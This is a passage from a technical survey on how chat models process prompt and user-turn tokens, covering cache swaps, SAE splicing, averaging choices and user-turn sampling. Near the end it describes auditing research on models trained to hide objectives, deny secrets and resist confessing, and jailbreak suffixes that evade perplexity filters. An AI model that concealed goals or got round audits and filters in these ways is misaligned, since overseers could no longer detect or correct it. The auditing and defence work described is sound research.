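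Some of these differences were trivial. When asked which of two bands was still together, the model normally answered only "Switchfoot". With the old cache, it added that the band was still together, which cut its score from 1.00 to 0.40 because the reference answer was one word. In another case, though, it named the wrong city for a man's death. An automatic score can't always distinguish extra wording from a wrong answer, so a sample of the answers is worth reading.

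Task success can also rise while fidelity falls. Tao and colleagues gave the updated model 192 retrieval questions, each about a 32,000-token prefix. It answered 49 correctly with its own cache. With the old cache, it missed 13 of those but answered 24 others correctly, so accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.3%. Comparing only the two accuracies would hide these 37 changed outcomes, so a test of whether a reconstruction is faithful needs to count changes in both directions, prompt by prompt.

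### Later turns and other prompts

A splice may damage information that the first answer doesn't need. If the user had also mentioned that the cake was for a party on Saturday, the model could suggest the same cake without that detail, and the damage would appear only when the user asked what day to bake it. We can test for this by keeping the splice on the first message, adding a follow-up question that depends on a detail in that message, and scoring the second answer. If the first answer repeats the detail, the model can read it there, which would hide the damage.

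The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of metric. Tao and colleagues measured the change in the updated model's predictions with a symmetric metric related to KL divergence that runs from 0 to 100. As prefixes grew from 512 to 32,000 tokens, the change stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 on ordinary web text but rose from 2.87 to 30.62 on the retrieval questions. Testing the old cache on web text alone would have left most of this change undetected. A model can usually use nearby words to continue an article, but it can get an arbitrary value from an earlier list only through the cache.

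*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also finds that answers change when a model uses a closely related model's cache, and recommends testing such reuse on the questions people intend to ask. The same advice applies to SAEs, so a test set for prompt-only splicing should include prompts whose answers depend on names, numbers and exceptions, as well as general requests that a model could answer from the topic alone.

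### Moving fine-tuned behaviour through the prompt

The most informative prompt-only experiment so far swaps caches between a chat model and a copy of it that was fine-tuned further. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned copies of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 12 narrow tasks. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and computed loss only on response tokens. Any change at prompt positions therefore came from training on the responses.

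They ran the swap in both directions. Giving the original model the fine-tuned copy's prompt cache tests whether that cache is enough to produce the new behaviour. Giving the copy the original's cache tests whether the behaviour needs it. Each rate comes from 20 free-running answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts. The broad pattern for prompt-only swaps was:

| What the training taught | Original model with the copy's prompt cache | Copy with the original's prompt cache |
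|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as answering in German or refusing everything | usually shows the behaviour | mostly loses it |
| Dispositions, such as harmful advice or agreeing with false claims | often shows it, if the swap includes the last prompt token | mostly loses it, less so for false claims |
| Skills, such as extracting records in a house format | mostly doesn't gain the skill | mostly keeps it |

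In the German test, the instructions were in English, and the swap left out the last prompt token, so the original Qwen2.5 model generated the whole answer with its own weights. It still answered in German 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the learning rate used to train the copy.

This is better evidence of repurposing than the studies of attention heads, because it separates the prompt's activations from the positions that read them. Training on responses changed the prompt's keys and values enough to change the answer of a model without that training. Loos and Eberle also extended the swap one token at a time and found that in Qwen2.5 the user's own words mostly added little to the effect. The large increases came at a few tokens of the system prompt and template, which were the same in every training example.

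For this token-by-token test they used fixed text and scored

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{orig}}}{D_{\text{orig}} + D_{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $D_{\text{orig}}$ and $D_{\text{tuned}}$ are the average KL divergences of the patched model's predictions from those of the original and the fine-tuned copy. A score of 0 matches the original and 1 matches the copy. But a score of 0.5 could mean divergences of 0.1 and 0.1, or of 3 and 3, where the patched model resembles neither. Loos and Eberle acknowledge this problem, and note that the score needn't correspond to the behaviour of a model that writes freely. Reporting the two divergences separately would remove the first problem.

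The results depend on how strongly the copy was trained. At learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, the setting for the main experiments, the copy stopped answering in German when it read the original's cache. It still answered in German 64% of the time at $10^{-4}$ and 86% of the time at $2\times10^{-4}$. Training all the weights had the same effect at learning rates about eight times lower. Stronger training seems to put the behaviour into the response computation as well, so these narrow experiments can't show how much of ordinary chat tuning acts through the prompt. They also cover only single answers, not later turns.

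Swapping the cache changes what later positions read at every layer, while an SAE is usually spliced in at one layer. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tested SAEs in LLaVA-NeXT, a chat model that receives an image as a series of prompt tokens. When they spliced in reconstructions at the image tokens only, the model's accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell slightly. When they spliced them in at every token, accuracy droped to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. Testing only the full splice would have hidden how well the SAEs preserved the image information needed for the answers. The full splice also covered the text of the question, so the drop may not have come from the response positions. Rajaram and colleagues suspect that the questions were too unlike the image captions they had used to train the SAEs.

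They also set all the image activations to zero, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions. After layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence, even though erasing the activations is far more drastic than any reconstruction error. This suggests that the necessary image information had already moved to the text positions. The judge graded coherence, however, and a fluent description can still be wrong about the picture.

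### Base activations in a chat model

The crosscoder study by Minder and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure which activation differences between a base model and a chat model affect the chat model's responses. It compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13.

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads two models at once. Both models process the same text, and a single encoder turns their two activations at each token into one list of feature strengths $f_j$. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one per model, so the reconstructions are

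$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ isn't, feature $j$ appears to belong only to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found that this label depends on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. A version that penalises large decoder vectors labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but about two thirds of them were also in the base model. A version that keeps only the strongest features in each batch labelled 134 as chat-only, and one of those was also in the base model.

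A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what it writes. To test for an effect, the team started from the base model's activation and added the chat model's version of a chosen set of features $S$:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

As Dumas and colleagues did with the diff-SAE, they ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how much of the KL gap it closed. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses.

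Two further replacements split each activation into what the crosscoder reconstructs and the error $\varepsilon$ that it leaves over. One combines the chat reconstruction with the base error, and the other does the reverse:

$$h_{\text{all}} = \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}, \qquad h_{\text{error}} = \tilde{h}^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$$

The first shows how much of the gap between the models the crosscoder captures, and the second shows how much it misses.

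Using the chat reconstruction reduced the KL by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. Minder and colleagues reported these early tokens separately because previous work had found that base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer, where the opening tokens set the kind of answer, such as a refusal or a list. They skipped the first token to allow a fair comparison with a later test on template tokens.

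Over whole responses, the chat model's error term reduced the KL slightly more than its reconstruction did, but over tokens 2 to 10 it did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. So the features capture most of what sets up an answer, but much of what distinguishes the chat model later on is in what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. A researcher who looked only at the first few tokens would greatly overrate the crosscoder.

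In the more reliable crosscoder, 40% of chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. The team therefore tried a replacement without a crosscoder, using the real chat activation at every template token and the base activation everywhere else. The KL was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10. These results were equal to or slightly better than those from the more chat-specific half of 3,176 selected features, which had cut the early KL by 50%.

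A few positions per conversation thus account for much of the difference between the two models' outputs. This may be partly because the base model's activations are especially poor substitutes at these unfamiliar markers. The experiment doesn't distinguish that effect from behaviour that chat tuning stored at those positions.

Although Minder and colleagues scored only the response, they replaced activations at every position in both the prompt and the response. Each scored prediction therefore came from a position whose own activation they had replaced, and the changes in the prompt could also affect it. The template test likewise used base activations for both the user's words and the assistant's words. The reductions of 59% and 78% describe the crosscoder's performance over the whole conversation, and they could be high even if the crosscoder handled the user's message badly.

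The same setup could answer the prompt-only question with three runs on the same responses, using base activations at prompt positions only, at response positions only, and at both. If the first run gave nearly as large a KL as the third, most of the difference that chat tuning makes at layer 13 would affect the answer through the prompt positions. The KLs from the first two runs may not add up to the third, because a base activation at a response position may change how that position uses the prompt. Repeating the first run with $h_{\text{all}}$ in place of the base activations would show how much of the prompt's effect on the answer the crosscoder captures.

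## Template tokens, outlier activations and averages

Cross-entropy, KL divergence and reconstruction error each give a value for every token. To get a single result, a researcher has to decide which tokens to include and how to average their values. These decisions can change a result on prompts as much as the choice of metric does. A chat prompt mixes free text with markers that hardly vary, and a few of its tokens have activations unlike those of the other tokens.

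### Averaging by role

Suppose a prompt has 20 template tokens and 30 tokens written by the user. The model has learned the template perfectly, so its loss there is zero. On the user's tokens it averages 3.25 nats, the clean loss on user prompts in the 2024 experiment with Mistral. The average over the whole prompt is

$$\frac{20 \times 0 + 30 \times 3.25}{50} = 1.95$$

which describes neither kind of token. It also depends on how much the user wrote. With the same loss per token, a 10-token message would give an average of 1.08 and a 300-token message 3.05. Two sets of users could therefore seem to differ in predictability when they differ only in the length of their messages.

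Markers that the model never learned to predict can instead raise the average. If four of the 20 template tokens have a loss of 10 nats, the average rises to 2.75, and those four tokens account for 29% of the total loss.

Some template tokens are deliberately included in the training loss. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025), a paper on attaching image encoders to chat models, reports that when only the encoder was trained, the system followed instructions badly unless the loss included some of the template's special tokens.

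Template text can also change between runs. The template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models inserts the current date (*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, 2026). Unless the researcher fixes the date, a test repeated on another day uses a different prompt.

Averaging each role separately avoids most of these problems, but a position's role depends on the metric. For prediction metrics such as KL, it is the role of the next token, while for reconstruction error (FVU) it is the role of the token at that position. In the conversation about capitals, the marker at position 6 counts as response for KL and as template for FVU. If a table lists both metrics by role, its columns therefore cover slightly different positions.

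Li and colleagues provide a rare example of separate figures for special tokens. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, either joining conversations and cutting the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens, or processing each conversation separately with the same maximum length. Errors on special tokens were many times the overall average:

| SAE training data | Squared error on special tokens, relative to all tokens | KL on special tokens, relative to all tokens |
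|---|---|---|
| Joined conversations cut into blocks | 20 times | 12 times |
| Separate conversations | 5 times | 22 times |

Processing conversations separately cut the squared error on special tokens to about a sixth, but cut the KL there by less than half. The overall averages don't show this difference.

The weighting of conversations matters too. For squared error, Li and colleagues average within each conversation first, then across conversations. The more common method pools all the tokens. With $C$ conversations, $n_c$ tokens in conversation $c$ and $\ell_{c,t}$ for the value at one token, the two averages are

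$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{conv}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_t \ell_{c,t}, \qquad \bar{\ell}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_c \sum_t \ell_{c,t}}{\sum_c n_c}$$

If a 10-token prompt has a mean loss of 4.0 and a 190-token prompt has a mean loss of 2.0, the average is 3.0 when each conversation counts equally and 2.1 when each token does. The first average suits a claim about typical users, and the second suits a claim about typical text.

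### Outlier activations

The 2024 splicing tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma filtered out extremely large activations. The researchers counted these activations on about 100,000 tokens of the Pile, without a chat template. They first rescaled each model's activations so that their average norm, or length, was $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector.

| Model | Norm threshold | Share of activations above it | Where they occurred |
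|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.05% | all at the start-of-sequence token |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% at the start-of-sequence token, 71% elsewhere in the first ten positions |
| Gemma 2B | 300 | 0.19% | all at the start-of-sequence token |
| Gemma 2B, chat version | 300 | 0.19% | all at the start-of-sequence token |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 0.19% | 63% at the start-of-sequence token, 26% at the first newline, 11% at paragraph symbols |
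| Mistral-7B Instruct | 200 | 0.22% | 53% at the start-of-sequence token, 46% at newlines |

An SAE trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's outlier activations very poorly, and vice versa. Replacing the original activations with these reconstructions caused errors that spread through the rest of the computation.

The percentages are low because the passages are long. For the base version of Qwen, 0.05% is about one token in 2,048, which is what one outlier at the start of each 2,048-token passage would produce. In a 25-token prompt, a single start-of-sequence token is 4% of the total, and the first ten positions are 40%. The team used the same thresholds on its short Alpaca prompts, so the filter may have removed a much larger share of tokens there.

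A single outlier can determine the FVU. Suppose 999 activations each have a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.3, and one outlier has a squared norm of 10,000. Without the outlier, the FVU is 0.30. With it, the FVU falls to about 0.03 if the SAE reconstructs the outlier perfectly, and rises to about 0.94 if the SAE outputs zero for it. An average that includes outliers can therefore make an SAE look much better or much worse on ordinary tokens than it is.

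Filtering out the outlier activations makes the average describe ordinary tokens, but it hides the SAE's poor performance on the outliers. The 2024 result that SAEs transfer between base and chat models applies only to the activations that remained after filtering, and the team didn't consider the exclusion ideal. After a short period of extra training to adapt it to the chat model, Mistral's base-model SAE performed well with the outliers included.

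"Filtering" a token can also mean two things. A researcher can keep the original activation at that position during the splice, which prevents a bad reconstruction there from affecting later tokens. Or the researcher can splice in the reconstruction and only drop that position from the average, in which case the error still affects the scores of later tokens. The first method can make an SAE look safe to use on a whole prompt when it isn't.

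Poor reconstruction may not be limited to a few extreme tokens. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B and sorted tokens into quarters by norm. A standard SAE's explained-variance score was 0.77 overall but −184 on the quarter with the largest norms, where its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. They point out that the score for a quarter divides by the variance within that quarter, which is much smaller than the overall variance.

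That can't be the full explanation, because if a quarter of reconstructions were that much too long, the overall score would also be far below zero. The two scores probably come from different tokens or settings, so −184 is not a reliable measure of the problem's size. Reporting error by norm is still a good idea if both scores cover the same tokens.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead rescales every activation to a norm of 1 before passing it to the SAE, so no token can dominate the squared error because its activation is large. The resulting error doesn't show whether the SAE could reproduce the original norm.

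### Exclusions in Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues left some tokens out of both SAE training and evaluation. They collected no activations from padding, start-of-sequence or end-of-sequence tokens. To train SAEs for Gemma 2 9B IT, they added the markers that open a user's turn to the start of ordinary documents and the markers that open the model's turn to the end. They trained the SAEs on every position except the opening user markers, whose activations have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

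This is a sensible use of an SAE's capacity, but it limits what the SAE can be used to test. An SAE that never trained on the user markers may reconstruct them poorly, so splicing it in across a whole prompt could disrupt the model at those positions and obscure how well the SAE reconstructs the user's words.

The team's main averages leave out padding and the tokens that start and end a sequence. Turn markers aren't on that list, so excluding "special tokens" doesn't necessarily exclude the whole template. McDougall and colleagues kept the same exclusions for Gemma Scope 2.

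Lieberum and colleagues also measured how reconstruction error changes with position. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then rose more slowly before levelling off. Because the prompt always comes before the response in a single exchange, a lower error on the prompt may reflect only its earlier position. Comparing prompt and response tokens at similar positions, using prompts of different lengths, would reduce this bias.

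### Why the first tokens are unusual

The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Llama and Qwen models this transformation moves the activation towards a particular direction, which an MLP in an early layer strongly amplifies. A few entries of the vector become enormous and stay that way until a layer near the end cancels them. In all seven models that the team tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced such an activation when placed first. Full stops and newlines can produce one even when they aren't first, because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

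The network normalises each activation before the attention layer uses it. When a few huge entries dominate a token's activation, normalisation produces almost the same vector for every such token, so the token's key is nearly constant. Some attention heads use that key as a default target. Researchers call the token an attention sink, since it attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. This would explain why a bad reconstruction of one start-of-sequence token can disturb a whole passage, because many heads at later positions depend on that token.

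The effect of a norm threshold also depends on the layer, and one chosen for a middle layer may remove nothing in an earlier one. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the huge values appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they arise abruptly in one layer, then keep a stable direction.

A token can attract attention without having a large norm. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation. Adding a normalisation step to the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed their measure of how common attention sinks were (46.0% against 44.7%). In a model like that, a filter based on norm could miss a token that many heads use as a sink.

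Researchers haven't agreed on why models develop these tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reviews several proposals. Sinks may keep attention from blending the tokens' representations too much, or they may absorb attention that a head doesn't need. The large norm may also weaken the gradients that accumulate at a token when many later positions attend to it. If so, it would limit how much the response loss can change the way the model processes the first tokens of a prompt during masked fine-tuning.

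Other tokens may be unusual for a different reason. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that its method of approximating activations made large errors at boundary tokens. These tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content tokens, but the amount of attention a token received didn't predict its error. Boundary tokens also didn't have unusually large values in the entries where outliers occur (a median of 0.71 against 0.73). Filtering by norm would therefore leave them in the average, so a researcher should look at the tokens with the largest errors instead of assuming that a norm filter has removed them.

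### With or without the template

The chat template can also change what a model writes. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight instruct models of up to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, along with their base versions. The test included ten prompts about the model itself, such as a request to describe what was happening computationally as it answered. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.8, and a judge model labelled the answers.

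| Share of answers to prompts about the model | Base model, plain text | Instruct model, plain text | Instruct model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaim feelings or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

With the same instruct weights, adding the template raised the rate of disclaimers by 17 percentage points and nearly eliminated claims of experience. Disclaimers increased and claims of experience decreased in all eight models.

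An instruct model still differs from its base model when the template is removed, so plain text is a separate test condition for a chat model rather than a neutral one. On plain text, the instruct models generated claims of having experiences almost three times as often as the base models did. The instruct models' average middle-layer activations there were 38% of the way from the base models' activations to their own activations with the template.

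The experiment used only ten prompts on this subject and one judge, which Maczan checked against 87 hand-labelled answers. It measured what the models wrote, not their loss on prompts, so it doesn't show how much the template would change an SAE's score. On factual questions the models almost never referred to themselves, with or without the template, so the effect depends on the prompt.

To study a chat model in normal use, a researcher should apply the template it was trained with. A comparison of two kinds of text should use the same format for both. The 2024 results for Mistral didn't allow this comparison, because the instructions had a template and the Pile text didn't. The gap between the two losses combines the effects of text, format and context length, so we can't attribute all of it to users being hard to predict.

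### System prompts

System prompts need separate treatment because they can be hundreds of tokens long and identical across thousands of conversations. When conversations open with the same system prompt, its activations, losses and SAE errors are the same each time, apart from rounding, because later text can't affect them. A thousand conversations with the same 500-token system prompt therefore contain 500,000 system-prompt tokens but only 500 distinct measurements.

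System prompt tokens can also dominate the average. With 30-token user messages, the system prompt makes up 94% of the text. Suppose the user's tokens have a loss of 3.25 nats. If the model has almost memorized the system prompt and its loss there is 0.05, the average is 0.23. With an unfamiliar system prompt at 2.50, the average is 2.54. The difference comes entirely from the system prompt, because the loss on the user's tokens is the same in both cases.

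A random split into training and test conversations often puts the same system prompt in both. An SAE could then memorise that prompt's activations and score well on the test without learning anything that carries over to new instructions. To measure performance on new system prompts, researchers should keep all conversations that share a system prompt on the same side of the split. Before sampling their test dialogues, Li and colleagues removed duplicates by looking for shared sequences of 20 units of text. Applying a rule like that to whole conversations could discard an original question merely because it follows a common system prompt, so it is better to check for duplicates separately in each role.

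*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares feature activity between models after excluding special tokens, early template positions and positions where the same token appears in many prompts. This keeps fixed text from dominating the comparison, but it could remove the positions that matter most. Fixed system and template tokens accounted for much of the effect in Loos and Eberle's cache swaps. It is safer to score the repeated text once, report it separately and keep it in any test of how the prompt affects the response.

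### What to report

Tokens in the same conversation aren't independent, which makes results less certain than the token count suggests. If each conversation contributes $m$ tokens and the values at any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tokens are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty prompts of 20 tokens with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 345 independent tokens, not 1,000. A researcher can account for this by resampling whole conversations when computing a confidence interval. To measure a change such as delta loss, the researcher should subtract the clean value from the spliced value at each token before resampling, because the difference usually varies much less than the loss itself.

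Results can also vary between SAEs trained in the same way, and resampling conversations can't reveal this variation. Naihin and Stambler trained three SAEs for each of their main designs and reported the spread.

Readers need the following details to interpret a score on prompt positions:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Loss mask | Which tokens carried loss at each stage of training, or that this is unknown |
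| Roles | A separate result for each role, how positions were assigned to roles, and which template the prompts used, if any |
| Exclusions | The rule, the share of tokens it removed from each role, whether the splice skipped those positions, and the result without the exclusion |
| Sampling temperature | The setting for any text that a model generated, including whether sampling was greedy |
| Number of tokens | The count for each role, with the number of conversations and of different system prompts |
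| Weighting | Whether each token or each conversation counts equally |
| Uncertainty | An interval based on whole conversations, and the spread across SAE training runs if there was more than one |

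## Behavioural evaluations that score or sample user turns

Researchers also use a chat model's predictions of user text without looking inside the network. They may have the model write the user's next message, or give it a message and record the probability it assigns to the words. Both methods rely on predictions that fine-tuning usually leaves out of the loss, and how much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

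### Letting the model write the user's next message

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, asked whether chat models can continue a conversation from the user's side. They took a question and an assistant's answer, added the marker that opens a user turn, and let the model write the turn. In the self-generated setting, the model under test had also written the answer. In the held-out setting, the question and answer came from an existing conversation, from which they had removed the final user message.

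The experiments covered eleven open models: eight from the Qwen3.5 family, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. The self-generated tests used five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFBench (following instructions). A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified each user turn by whether it was a genuine follow-up, meaning a response to something specific in the conversation, such as a request for a shorter version of a cover letter. Repeating the original question didn't count.

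These are the results for the Qwen3.5 models, where T is the sampling temperature and T = 0 means greedy sampling:

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Follow-ups on GSM8K, T = 0 (%) | GSM8K, T = 1 (%) | GPQA Diamond, T = 1 (%) | IFBench, T = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| 2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 21.7 |
| 4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 25.0 |
| 9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 36.0 |
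| 27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 35.9 | 30.7 |
| 35B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| 122B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| 397B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |

A model's ability to write follow-ups is not closely related to its task accuracy. On GSM8K at temperature 1.0, the rank correlation between the two across these eight models is 0.06. The same is true between model families. With greedy sampling on GPQA Diamond, the gpt-oss models answered 61% to 67% of the questions correctly and wrote follow-ups 17% to 21% of the time, while the largest Qwen model answered 86% correctly and wrote follow-ups 0.5% of the time.

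Greedy sampling makes the ability look rarer than it is. Suppose a model has a 60% probability of repeating the original question word for word and spreads the other 40% over thousands of follow-ups. Greedy sampling would almost always repeat the question, although 40% of samples at temperature 1.0 would be follow-ups. Greedy sampling doesn't explain every low rate, because gpt-oss-120b reached only 0.1% on GSM8K even at temperature 1.0.

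The model families also failed in different ways. With greedy sampling, the Qwen models repeated the user's question in 78.5% of cases, and the gpt-oss models copied or paraphrased the assistant's answer in 70.2%. GLM-4.7 most often wrote a plan for answering, as an assistant would.

Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, which a real user would probably notice. GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%, gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0% to 24%, and Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at 0%. Some other comparisons are less certain because the paper gives conflicting baselines. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, the rate with full answers is 1.0% in one table and 20.7% in another, so the 18.7% after truncation could be a large rise or no rise.

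The measured follow-up rate also depends on the judge. On the held-out conversations, an earlier and smaller judge found follow-ups in 26.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 mini found them in 18.5%. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with human annotators 90.5% of the time, but it accepted some text that no user would write. For example, it labelled as genuine a follow-up from gpt-oss-120b that opens with the marker for the model's private reasoning and then works on an unfinished part of a chemistry problem.

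### What the follow-up rate says about masked training

One possible cause of a low follow-up rate is that most training conversations had only one exchange, which would make a new question the most likely text after the marker that opens a user turn. Masking could also contribute, because it leaves the predictions of later user messages uncorrected. The low rates don't show that chat tuning removed an ability the base models had, because the experiment included no base models and Shekkizhar and colleagues had no access to the models' post-training data.

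They ran one experiment with a known loss mask, training Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn examples built from 200 mathematics problems to make it a better collaborator. One version used supervised fine-tuning with loss only on the assistant's turns, and the other used reinforcement learning with rewards for conversation quality.

| Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Follow-ups on IFBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | HealthBench, held-out (%) | Coval, held-out (%) |
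|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 36.7 | 19.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.3 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.5 | 29.0 |

Follow-ups became more common even though neither method trained the model to write them. The IFBench and GPQA figures are hard to interpret because the trained model also wrote the answers it was following up, and it may have ended more of them with a question to the user. The HealthBench and Coval conversations were the same for all three versions, and the follow-up rate rose there too.

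Training on the assistant's words can therefore change what a model writes as the user. The follow-up rate is a fair measure of that behaviour, whichever loss mask was used in training. It is weaker evidence of what the model has learned about users, because the same 2B model wrote follow-ups about 1% of the time after benchmark answers and 37% of the time in the health conversations.

### Instructions from an empty prompt

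In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the template text that comes before a user's first message. The model wrote a plausible user request, which the team sent back in the usual format to get an answer. Repeating this with the 8B and 70B versions produced 4 million instructions with answers. On some tests, a base Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on this data performed about as well as Meta's own chat version, which was trained on far more examples.

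Xu and colleagues note that the method works even when the instructions were excluded from the loss during fine-tuning. They suggest that the models keep an implicit memory of the kinds of instructions they trained on. Pretraining on questions and requests must also help. The method was less reliable for later turns, where the 8B model in particular sometimes lost track of the user's role. This fits Shekkizhar and colleagues' results, because a model that always starts a new question does well at *Magpie*'s task but fails theirs.

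Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, checked the memory hypothesis on OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They sampled text from the model and searched its fine-tuning data for the example closest in meaning to each sample. The average similarity was 0.892 when the prompt included the marker for a user turn and 0.857 when it contained only the start-of-text marker. Some samples were near copies of training problems. Using this as evidence about masked text would require checking which tokens carried loss in OLMo 2.

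Response training could create such a memory without any loss on the instructions. Loos and Eberle showed, by swapping caches, that behaviour learned from responses can act through the fixed tokens of the system prompt and template. If fine-tuning also stores information about the usual kind of request in the activations at those tokens, because it helps the model answer, those activations could steer the model towards such requests when it writes the user's turn.

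### What a masked role can reveal in an audit

Auditors sample user turns to find out what a model conceals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this technique in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which studied a model trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. They proposed that the training to conceal the objective applies mainly to the assistant's role, so user turns might reveal what the model withholds as the assistant.

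The loss mask makes it plausible that a model would reveal a secret when it writes the user's turn. If developers train a model to use a secret in its answers but deny knowing it, the loss on the denials lowers the probability of naming the secret in an assistant turn. The user's turn is masked, so no loss there penalises naming it. Both roles use the same weights, so the model can draw on the secret when it writes as the user. Training didn't optimise user turns for accuracy, though, so an auditor should treat a revealing one as a lead to check.

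*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on three kinds of models with secrets. One acted on the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender, another followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the third gave hints about a secret word. The researchers wrote a short conversation about the secret, began the user's next message with words such as "Yes, it's:", and let the model finish the message. A second model then guessed the secret, succeeding over 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instructions.

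The method worked much worse for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the word, and that asking for it in another language helped. Suppression learned in the assistant's role can therefore spread to the user's role. It's unclear how much of the success came from changing roles, because starting the *assistant's* reply with suitable words also worked over 90% of the time in the same two settings.

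*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that measured how often an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviours built into 56 models. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access, and adding a simple tool for sampling user turns did not improve this. A version of the tool in which another model generated up to 100 varied contexts at once raised the success rate to 53.2%.

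That gain doesn't mainly come from masked roles. It was concentrated in models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, which have no user turns to mask. The investigator also had a limit on how much it could write but not on how much it could read, so a tool that returned 100 samples gave it far more text to work with. Sampling plain text without a template did slightly better than sampling user turns, at 58.0%. (Maczan's experiment also found that removing the template changed how models described themselves.)

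One of the models trained on conversations offers clearer evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and to behave normally with everyone else. They computed loss only on the assistant's messages. When the model wrote user turns, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts. The investigator rarely identified it through ordinary chat. A second round of training, which taught the model not to confess, included more of the same conversations, so the result holds for untrained tokens only if that round also computed loss only on the assistant's messages.

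Training can also make a model more resistant to the technique. On the conversation-trained models with the strongest training against confessions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who trained directly on user turns could also train a model not to reveal hidden information in them.

### Perplexity as a filter for abnormal prompts

Perplexity can flag prompts that look unlike normal text. In 2023, perplexity filters were mainly aimed at attacks that append an optimised string of near-gibberish to a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that a perplexity filter caught all such prompts from one optimiser but let through all the harmful requests that had no added string. When the strings were also optimised for low perplexity, nearly all the attacks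 passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that scored short windows of text.

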